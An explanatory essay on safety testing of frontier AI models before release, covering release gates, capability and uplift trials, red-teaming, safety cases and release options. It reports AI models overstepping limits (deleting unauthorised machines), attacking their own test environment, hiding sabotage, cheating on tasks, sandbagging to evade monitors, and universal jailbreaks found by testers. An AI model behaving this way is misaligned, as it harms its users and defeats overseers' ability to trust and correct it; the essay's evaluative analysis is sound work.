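# Safety evaluation before the release of frontier AI models, and matching release to assessed risk

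## What does it mean to make release depend on a safety evaluation?

Safety evaluation before release means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to contain them, before people outside the company that built it can use it. A release gate is a rule that makes release depend on those tests. The developer may not release the model, or may release it only in restricted form, until someone has shown the evidence about its safety that the rule requires. Most debate over these gates concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

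*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples of such capabilities are helping a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to the individual, hacking on a catastrophic scale, and evading human control through deception. The definition says "could" because a regulator has to decide which models need testing before anyone has tested them. The paper suggests the amount of computing power used in training as a first rough filter, but acknowledges that better data and new algorithms also produce leading models, and that its definition is too imprecise for use in law.

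Others define the frontier by comparison with existing models. The voluntary commitments that companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul define frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for training compute. Such a definition stays current as the technology advances, but a developer may not learn that it applies until the model exists. Developers can check a compute threshold before training starts, although the threshold eventually goes out of date.

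"Release" also covers more than a public launch. A company can keep the model on its own servers and let the public use it through an app or a programming interface. It can restrict access to selected or vetted users, or stage the release by widening access in steps, with a review between them. It can publish the model's parameters, the learned numbers that make the model work. Anyone can then run and alter this open-weights model, and the developer cannot take it back. The company can also use the model internally without releasing it outside, which is known as internal deployment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most advanced systems often run inside the company first, and that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal deployment than about public launches. A safety check made only at the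 public launch therefore comes after some of the risk has begun, including the risk that someone steals the model.

### Evidence, examiner and decision

Any release gate has three parts: the required evidence, the examiner who produces or checks it, and the decision that depends on it.

Anderljung and colleagues singled out two questions for safety evaluations: which dangerous capabilities the model has or could have, and how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. Capability evaluations address the first. Testers set the model tasks in areas such as hacking or biology and try to elicit its full ability with better prompts, tools, retries or further training. Red-teaming, in which testers attack the model and its safeguards, bears more on the second. Neither result measures risk by itself. A model that repeats easily found instructions for a weapon adds little risk, so Anderljung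 and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if access to it significantly increases the risk of harm over what people could do without the model. That increase is the marginal risk of a release. The residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

The examiner may be the developer itself, an outside firm or academic group, or a government body. Outside examiners are less likely to be lenient with a product they do not sell, but independence alone is not enough. Anderljung and colleagues said they also need expertise with current models, access close to what real users would have, and enough money and time. They warned that a shallow audit can give false assurance.

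The release decision is the part most often left vague. In ordinary risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before testing, compares the results with them, and adds safeguards and tests again if the risk is too high. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as their criteria. These are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards or a narrower release. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies apply these thresholds unevenly. Some stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others add particular protections. Companies also often leave no safety margin in case the tests understated the model's ability.

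Gates also differ in how much say they give to anyone outside the company. In rising order of strength, there are four:

1. Publication: the developer must publish its test results or its safety plans.
2. Notification: the developer must report to an authority, which can receive details too sensitive to publish.
3. Access: the developer must let an authority test the model for itself.
4. Approval: the developer may not release the model until an authority has agreed.

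Under publication, notification and access requirements, the developer still decides whether to release the model. The prospect of embarrassment, a lawsuit or a later fine may influence that decision, but only an approval requirement lets someone else block release. The order reflects formal power over release, not how much anyone learns about the model. An approving authority that reads only the developer's own paperwork may catch fewer problems than a well-staffed testing body with no veto.

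Anderljung and colleagues described much the same range of tools, from voluntary disclosure through compulsory reporting and audits to licensing. They placed a supervisory authority between audits and licences, with the power to name offenders publicly, fine them and, in egregious cases, bar them from the market. Such an authority would penalise developers after a breach, whereas a licence would be required before they act. They also distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely, which they compared to drug approval, from a licence to develop one, which could require security against theft before training begins. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk AI activities, and whether governments should have this power remains in dispute.

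Not every government body that tests AI models is a regulator. A regulator has legal powers to demand information, inspect, penalise and sometimes forbid, whereas a testing institute works by agreement with companies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a testing institute. techUK (2024), a trade association, told its members that the institute was not a regulator and intended its evaluations as early warnings rather than as stamps of "safe" or "unsafe". Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment.

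Such institutes are worth having even without legal powers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers' own safety research follows no common standard of quality, and that only governments hold the secret knowledge some national-security tests require. The institute's director said that companies share unreleased models because they want to know about dangers in their software (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). But a company that wants this information may still not want to wait for it. In August 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still defending the voluntary system but would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

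### From GPT-2 to the summit commitments

GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, was an early case of a developer tying release to evidence. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI feared people would use the larger models to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. Since performance tends to improve with size, the smaller versions could serve as a trial for the larger ones.

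OpenAI used the intervals to collect evidence. It gave four outside institutions access to the model under research agreements. Cornell University studied how readily people fall for machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might misuse the model. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could detect its output. OpenAI's staff also monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found discussion of misuse, much of it by people with little technical understanding, but no sign of anyone carrying it out on a large scale.

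This "minimal evidence of misuse" helped to justify the full release. It was better evidence about amateurs than about governments and organised criminals, whose activity Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged would probably not show up through monitoring forums. OpenAI also soon lost control of the pace, when students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. The OpenAI team concluded that secrecy was no longer workable once it had described the model and released the smaller versions. Staging the release did allow time to study the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a later survey of release methods, describes a less successful case in which Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

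With GPT-2, OpenAI chose the evidence, judged it and made the decision. Four years later, Anderljung and 23 co-authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed that safety standards, eventually backed by law, should govern these steps. Developers would assess risk before deployment, submit to outside scrutiny, follow set rules on how to deploy a model given its assessed risk, and respond to new information afterwards. The proposal included an example of deployment rules with four levels.

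| Assessed risk | What should follow | Example of a system |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk: severe harm is extremely unlikely, even if later techniques substantially enhance the model | No extra restrictions from frontier regulation; other AI rules still apply | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones |
| No severe risk discovered, but notable uncertainty | Possible limits on transferring the weights to high-risk parties, and careful monitoring; after a period such as 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model could move to the "no severe risk" level | An assistant that reads and synthesises scientific literature at human level but cannot generate novel insights |
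| Some severe risks discovered, but some safe uses | State-of-the-art safeguards, such as identity checks on users, limits on fine-tuning (further training), bans on some applications and strict monitoring, with tests of how reliable the safeguards are | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but, without significant safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape them |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reduce with sufficiently high confidence | No deployment; protection against theft; the developer considers deleting the model, and experiments further only with great caution and independent expert advice, possibly subject to regulatory approval | An assistant that can design new pathogens capable of a COVID-level pandemic and order their manufacture by itself |

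Under this scheme, the choice between restricted deployment and no deployment depends on confidence in the safeguards, so a very dangerous capability does not by itself rule out a release. When the tests are inconclusive, the scheme allows release with monitoring, which gives the developer the benefit of the doubt. This is defensible only while someone can still act on what the monitoring finds. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat a light version of the assessment regularly, for example every three months, and to be able to roll a model back quickly. However, a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies.

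Governments took up the idea of outside testing in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Ten countries and the European Union, together with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, recognised the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). This was access in the sense used above, but it was voluntary. Four major developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment, but Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

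At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, among them Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They would deploy a model only if they assessed that the risk remaining after mitigation would stay below those thresholds. If no safeguards could keep risk that low, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, and to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors such as their home governments.

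Each company sets its own thresholds, with government input only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, so this gate is less strict than it looks on paper. The text that AGORA reproduces also lets companies change their approach later if they explain the change publicly. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promises and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

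In 2026 the question became urgent, mainly because of hacking. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing its large increase in capabilities, and in June Executive Order 14409 told US agencies to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to such models. That month, before the scheme was ready, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its top models, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) noted in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the same administration had, on its first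 day, rescinded a requirement that companies submit safety tests to the government. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 other countries on public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for mitigating risk and controlling deployment.

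## What would a developer have to show before release?

Developers have no settled list of the evidence they should show before releasing a frontier model. Most risk-management standards for AI were written for narrow systems, and Ziosi and colleagues found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of general-purpose AI. In practice, the evidence is whatever developers and outside testers have learned to collect. Developers publish much of it in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

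GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful example because its testing was broad. Sol is the most capable of three models that OpenAI previewed in June 2026 and released generally in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers tests of what Sol can do, attacks on its safeguards and checks for deceptive behaviour. OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, a company policy with two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. It rated Sol High in hacking and in biology and chemistry, but Critical in neither.

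### What the model can do

The simplest capability evaluation is an exam. OpenAI gave Sol 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, and Sol earned credit for a question only if it picked every true statement and no false ones. It scored 55.5%, while the 36 virologists who took the same test averaged 22.1%. OpenAI treats a score of about 31%, roughly that of an expert at the 80th percentile, as a sign that a model may be High.

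The GPT-5.6 models passed three of OpenAI's four markers for High in biology. They missed the fourth, a test of repairing published laboratory protocols, where Sol scored 43.5% against a marker of 54%. They also missed all three markers for Critical, which concern protein and DNA design and stand in for inventing a new pathogen. Those markers depend largely on judgement, and for two of them OpenAI relied on its own specialists and a survey of 20 outside experts. A developer that cites such a test therefore has to justify the pass mark as well as the score.

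A model may score low because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to draw it out. Elicitation is the attempt to rule out the second explanation. Besides improving the prompts and tools, testers have to account for refusals, because refusing a dangerous question is marked the same as not knowing the answer. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4 scored 65% as marked and 83.8% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The threshold was 80%, so whether the model exceeded it depended on how refusals were counted. For Sol, the nonprofit SecureBio ran its biology tests with the content filters switched off and included a "railfree" version of the model.

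Even after this work, OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, since further training, longer runs or different tools could reveal more capability. A success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure is weak evidence that it lacks one unless the testers tried hard to draw it out. A regulator would therefore need to know how long the model ran, with what tools and budget, and whether it was still refusing tasks.

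Hacking tests range from puzzles to real software. Sol solved 96.7% of OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. That score is too close to the maximum for the test to still distinguish between strong models. UK AISI had Sol attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. It never completed the attack on a second, better-protected network, although it reached step 21 of 23 three times. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once it was inside them and had been told to attack, but noted that real networks are larger and more complicated than the simulated ones.

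The security firm Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on current commercial products. According to its report, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the hardest suite gives the model an objective on a real system and no hint of where to look or how to attack. Sol solved 19 of the 197 challenges and none of the nine hardest. In some of the challenges it solved, it exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems.

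The most important test was for the Critical level. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in hacking if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them at every level of severity. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make software do something its owner did not allow. A model also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish. OpenAI gave Sol the source code of widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, and let it run research campaigns lasting several days. A crash counted only as a lead, and to get credit for an exploit, Sol had to produce a demonstration that separate checking software could confirm.

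OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome, Sol found bugs and built parts of exploits, such as ways to interfere with a program's memory. It did not join them into a full working chain by itself, which an attacker usually needs because modern browsers have several layers of defence. According to OpenAI, Sol searched widely enough but failed mainly because it was poor at deciding which leads deserved more work and at turning crashes into something it could control. OpenAI therefore rated it below Critical.

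That finding applies only to the conditions OpenAI tested. Pedhapati's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reports that Sol's most powerful setting, starting from flaws that had already been patched, built a working Chrome exploit with a little human guidance. The finding also applies to only one model, which its successor, Astra, overtook within weeks. OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Experts had tested Astra against a hardened browser, and it built a full exploit chain that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

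Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into exploits. The model might have seen the material in training, so OpenAI assembled a new test from 20 more recent flaws. While working on them, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. A developer that relies on public tests should expect to have to build new ones too.

### Whether people do better with the model

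A model's exam score does not show whether a person would get further with the model than without it. Researchers call that difference uplift, and a randomised trial measures it directly. The largest public trial in biology is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups had internet access, but AI tools were blocked for one group of 76. The other 77 could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks were measuring small volumes accurately, growing human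 cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together they imitated reverse genetics, the making of a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, which just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, and was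 ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked in the last four tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI help reduced the chance of success.

The main result is reasonable evidence against a very large effect on novices in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Hardly anyone did, and so few successes provide little information about AI's effect. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

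The trial is more useful for understanding why models' good exam scores may not carry over to laboratory work. The models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and novices are poorly equipped to notice such errors. Experts wrote most biology benchmark questions in technical language, and a beginner would not know to ask them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because people learn laboratory technique better by watching it.

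Such a trial is difficult to require before release because it is slow. This one took eight weeks to run and appeared six months after it ended, by which time newer models were available. Hong and colleagues also caution against using it as an estimate of the worst case, and they had removed some of the hardest parts of a real project, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 suggests a workable approach, in which a developer applies safeguards on the basis of quick tests and can relax them later if slower trials justify it. OpenAI treated the models as High in biology as a precaution, because of the exam scores, and said that further laboratory trials might change the conclusion.

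### Attacking the safeguards

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to show that safeguards will keep the wrong people from using that ability. Sol has several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained it to refuse prohibited requests. While Sol writes an answer, small classifiers monitor its internal activity and can pause the output for a closer check. A second AI model reviews suspicious conversations and blocks dangerous answers, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

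The simplest test of such a system is to run known dangerous conversations through it and count how many it catches. On a deliberately difficult set, OpenAI found that Sol's monitoring caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% in hacking. Red-teaming is also needed because a real attacker can change tactics when the safeguards block an attempt, which a fixed set of examples doesn't test.

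Red-teamers look above all for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work for many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or about 80 years on one chip, to search for them automatically. It then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks when jailbroken and 83.6% normally, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

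The zero is the result of only one attack, however. Four private red-teaming organisations also worked on Sol for more than a month, and UK AISI attacked it in several rounds. These testers had help that a criminal would lack, including access to the monitoring model's reasoning and live reports of what the classifiers had flagged. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some let Sol carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and writing exploits, with no apparent loss of skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak before launch, but UK AISI expected further attempts to find similar ones.

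This result should count for more than the 700,000 GPU-hours, which measure how hard the developer looked, because a few skilled people then found what that search had missed. They had inside information, so an ordinary attacker would probably need longer, but nobody has published how much longer.

A regulator also needs some way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed four criteria, which the company was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

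1. **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
2. **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique unlocks.
3. **Ease of weaponisation:** how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. A single prompt that works at once scores high, and one that needs skill and many retries scores low.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily other people can obtain the technique.

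The proposal followed a dispute over a jailbreak of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, so the jailbreak scores low on the first criterion. The jailbreaks that UK AISI found in Sol would score much higher on capability gain and breadth, but probably lower on discoverability, since the testers had privileged access.

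The criteria are sensible, and the first is another name for a jailbreak's marginal risk. But Anthropic's outline has no rule for combining the four scores, which can change at different speeds. Posting a technique online raises its discoverability overnight but doesn't change the capability it unlocks, so a regulator would be unwise to dismiss a powerful jailbreak because few people know it yet.

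Stronger safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this safety margin, not dangerous ones. It made the margin for Fable 5 larger than in any earlier launch. After the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Because a system could stop every attack by blocking every request, a developer's evidence about safeguards should include how often they block harmless requests.

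### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a tester makes n attempts to get a prohibited answer and the safeguards stop all of them. The true failure rate, p, need not be zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n.

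With 300 clean attempts, then, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If a service receives a million requests of the same kind, up to 10,000 of them could succeed. To show that no more than one in a million gets through, a tester would need about three million attempts without a single failure. The same reasoning applies to tests of ability. Sol failed all ten of its attempts on UK AISI's better-protected network, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of about 26% for its chance of success on each attempt. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for numbers this small.)

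All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the requests the service will receive. That may be fair for accidental failures if the tester draws examples at random from ordinary use, but it is a poor assumption about attackers, who choose the requests most likely to work and learn from each refusal. A tester may learn little more from three hundred prompts that vary five basic ideas than from five prompts. Once somebody finds a universal jailbreak, other people can also copy it, and the failure rate for those who use it may jump from nearly zero to nearly one.

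Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed, even if the attacker learns nothing from failures. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. One of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accounts for this by giving the attacker a fixed number of attempts and counting the defence as successful only if it holds against all of them. This is a better measure than an average refusal rate, although it still covers only the attackers that OpenAI used. For determined misuse, it may be more useful to measure how long a skilled team needs to break the system and how long the developer needs to notice and fix the break.

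### Deception and unauthorised actions

People can misuse a model to cause harm, but a model acting on its own as an agent, with access to files and networks, can also do damage that no user asked for. Testers look for this behavior in ordinary work and in situations designed to provoke it.

To test a new model on ordinary work, OpenAI has it write the next step in past conversations, in place of the old model, and grades the outcome. On coding work from inside the company, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, although such actions remained rare. In real use at OpenAI, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and stopped the processes running on them. OpenAI found no sign of a wider plan behind such behaviour and attributed it mostly to overeagerness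 to finish the job. The method is realistic, and Sol very rarely showed any suspicion that it was being tested, but ordinary work seldom gives a model much temptation to misbehave.

A honeypot test gives a model an opportunity to misbehave. In OpenAI's version, the model was given the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. OpenAI reported in September that Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried this in 56% of the tests. Astra never did. The comparison is encouraging about Astra, but less so about the evidence behind Sol's release. OpenAI built the test after agents running the same benchmark had broken into another company's systems, and it published Sol's score almost two months after the model's general release.

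UK AISI tested Sol for sabotage by giving it AI safety research tasks, and found no confirmed case in which Sol deliberately did them badly. In a second test, the institute placed Sol partway through work where sabotage had already begun. Sol actively continued the sabotage about 1% of the time, a rate similar to GPT-5.5's. In roughly three-quarters of those cases, it considered the sabotage in its private reasoning but did not mention it to the user.

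Any capability test could also understate how dangerous a model is, because the model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly and found that its accuracy did not drop. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. Because the testers applied pressure, this result doesn't show that Astra is inclined to sandbag, only that it can. Even so, a developer can no longer offer a clean monitoring record as proof that the model performed as well as it could.

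METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had already tried to measure the longest software task Sol could complete alone, but it detected so much cheating by Sol that it did not consider the result robust. It relied on other evidence to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

Tests of this kind are good at finding bad behaviour and comparing one model with the next. They are much less reliable for showing that a model will behave well outside the test, especially because models sometimes detect that they are being tested. OpenAI added a similar warning to Astra's system card six days after publishing the card.

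### Protecting the weights

Sol's classifiers, monitoring and account bans run on OpenAI's servers. Someone who stole the model's weights could run it without them and use further training to remove its refusals. The evidence about safeguards is therefore worth little without evidence that the weights are secure.

There is little public information about how developers protect model weights. OpenAI's system card for Sol covers this in one paragraph, which lists controls on who can reach the weights, hardened infrastructure, limits on data leaving the network, monitoring, and teams that watch for intruders and disloyal staff. It contains no test results. For Astra, OpenAI added encryption of the stored model and stricter isolation, but again did not say how well these measures had withstood attack.

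Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. But that is no reason for a regulator to accept a list of measures in place of results. A developer could hire specialists to try to steal the weights, then show the regulator in confidence how far they got and how quickly staff noticed and reacted, including what staff missed. As with jailbreaks, a successful attempt would be much more informative than a single failed one, which would prove little.

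### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Test results alone do not settle whether a model should be released. A system card can list dozens of results without explaining why they justify a release. A safety case is meant to supply that explanation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. The developer makes a claim about a particular model in a particular use, presents evidence, and explains how the evidence supports the claim, so that critics can challenge a specific step.

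The claim depends on how much risk counts as acceptable, which companies have mostly avoided specifying. Stelling and colleagues graded the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. OpenAI's standard for releasing Sol was that its safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it gave no numerical threshold.

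According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for frontier AI typically use three kinds of argument: that the model cannot do the dangerous thing (inability), that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could do it (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt it (alignment).

"The model cannot do it" is the more robust claim while it is true. It still holds if someone steals the weights or breaks every classifier, and it is the only one of the three that provides much reassurance about open weights. The developer has to support it with thorough elicitation, and it can stop being true when people find better tools for the same model. "The safeguards stop it" lets a developer release a far more capable model, but it commits the company to keeping those safeguards working against people trying to defeat them. It also depends on the weights staying on the company's servers.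 As models improve, developers have to rely more on control. OpenAI did so with Astra, which it released even though it could no longer argue that the model was below Critical.

Sol needed both arguments. The claim in a short safety case for its hacking risk might be that general access to Sol through OpenAI's own services does not create an unacceptable risk of severe cyberattacks. Four steps would have to support that claim.

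| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sol cannot carry out full attacks on well-protected targets by itself | No full exploit chain in Chromium, Firefox or other hardened software; UK AISI's better-protected network defeated it ten times out of ten | The results are a lower bound, and they say little about a skilled attacker working with Sol |
| Safeguards stop attackers from using the abilities Sol does have | Monitoring caught 80.6% of hard cases; OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that testers reported | UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round and expected more |
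| Sol will not launch a harmful attack unprompted | UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage of safety research; serious unwanted actions were rare in simulated use | Sol went after the security systems in 56% of the later honeypot tests |
| Nobody steals the weights | OpenAI lists several layers of security | No published test results |

The second step is the weakest. The first covers only well-protected targets, and UK AISI's tests indicate that Sol can attack small networks with poor defences. OpenAI accepts that this matters, since its threat model includes moderately skilled people who attack many weak targets at once. The safeguards have to deal with these attackers, but UK AISI repeatedly broke them. The fourth step has less evidence behind it, but no published result contradicts it.

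OpenAI defends the second step mainly by arguing that a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so needing a new jailbreak for each one would quickly make the attack impractical. This is a good argument for narrow jailbreaks, but it fails for the ones UK AISI found, because some of them kept working through long hacking tasks. For those, OpenAI has to rely on its claim that it would notice an attacker and shut the account before much harm was done. The company describes how it reviews and bans accounts, but it gives no figures for how long that takes.

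OpenAI also argues that Sol is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so broad access helps defenders more than attackers. That may well be right, but it is a claim that the benefits outweigh the risk, and a regulator should assess it separately from the claim that the risk is small. To repair the second step, OpenAI could have a new team with no inside information attack Sol from ordinary accounts, and report how many hours the team needed to break the safeguards and how many more passed before the company cut off the team's access.

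## How can the form of release be matched to the assessed risk?

A safety case covers only a particular use, so a developer that cannot defend giving a model to everyone may still be able to defend giving it to a few hundred organisations, or using it only inside the company. The choice affects who can misuse the model, how much of that misuse the developer can see, and whether the developer can withdraw the model if the assessment proves wrong.

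### The options, from narrowest to widest

In 2023 Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* replaced the usual choice between "open" and "closed" with six steps. They range from fully closed models, such as Google's image generator Imagen, through staged release, hosted apps and programming interfaces, to downloadable models and fully open ones, such as the language model BLOOM. Each step towards openness lets more outsiders study a model and find its faults, but gives the developer less control over misuse. The steps differ mainly in how people access a model. Developers now also vary which users get access and which safeguards apply to them, so the current list of options is somewhat different.

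| Form of release | Who could misuse the model | What the developer can monitor | Whether the developer can reverse the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release and no internal use | Thieves who copy the weights, and staff who can reach them | Attempts to reach the weights | There is nothing to reverse |
| Internal deployment | Employees, intruders, and the model itself if it acts against instructions | All use, if the company keeps logs | Yes, but code that the model wrote and models that it helped to train remain |
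| Government testers | The people above, and anyone who breaks into the testing body | Some use; an agency may keep secret tests to itself | Yes, while the model stays on the developer's servers |
| Vetted partners | A dishonest employee of a partner, or a hacker who takes over its account | Most use, by customers whose identity the developer knows | Yes, but partners keep what they have already produced |
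| General access with safeguards | Anyone who can get past the safeguards | Most use, but across millions of accounts, many without a confirmed identity | Yes, but users keep the answers they have received |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable computers, since users can train the safeguards away | Nothing on other people's computers | No |

The table is ordered by how many people get the model, which is not quite the order of risk. Testers and vetted partners often use versions with fewer safeguards, so one dishonest partner could do more damage than many ordinary users.

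Internal deployment is also riskier than its place in the table suggests, even though it rules out misuse by the public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, warns that a model widely used inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. For models that can automate AI research, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that even insiders with full access, including the chief executive, could not use them to cause a catastrophe.

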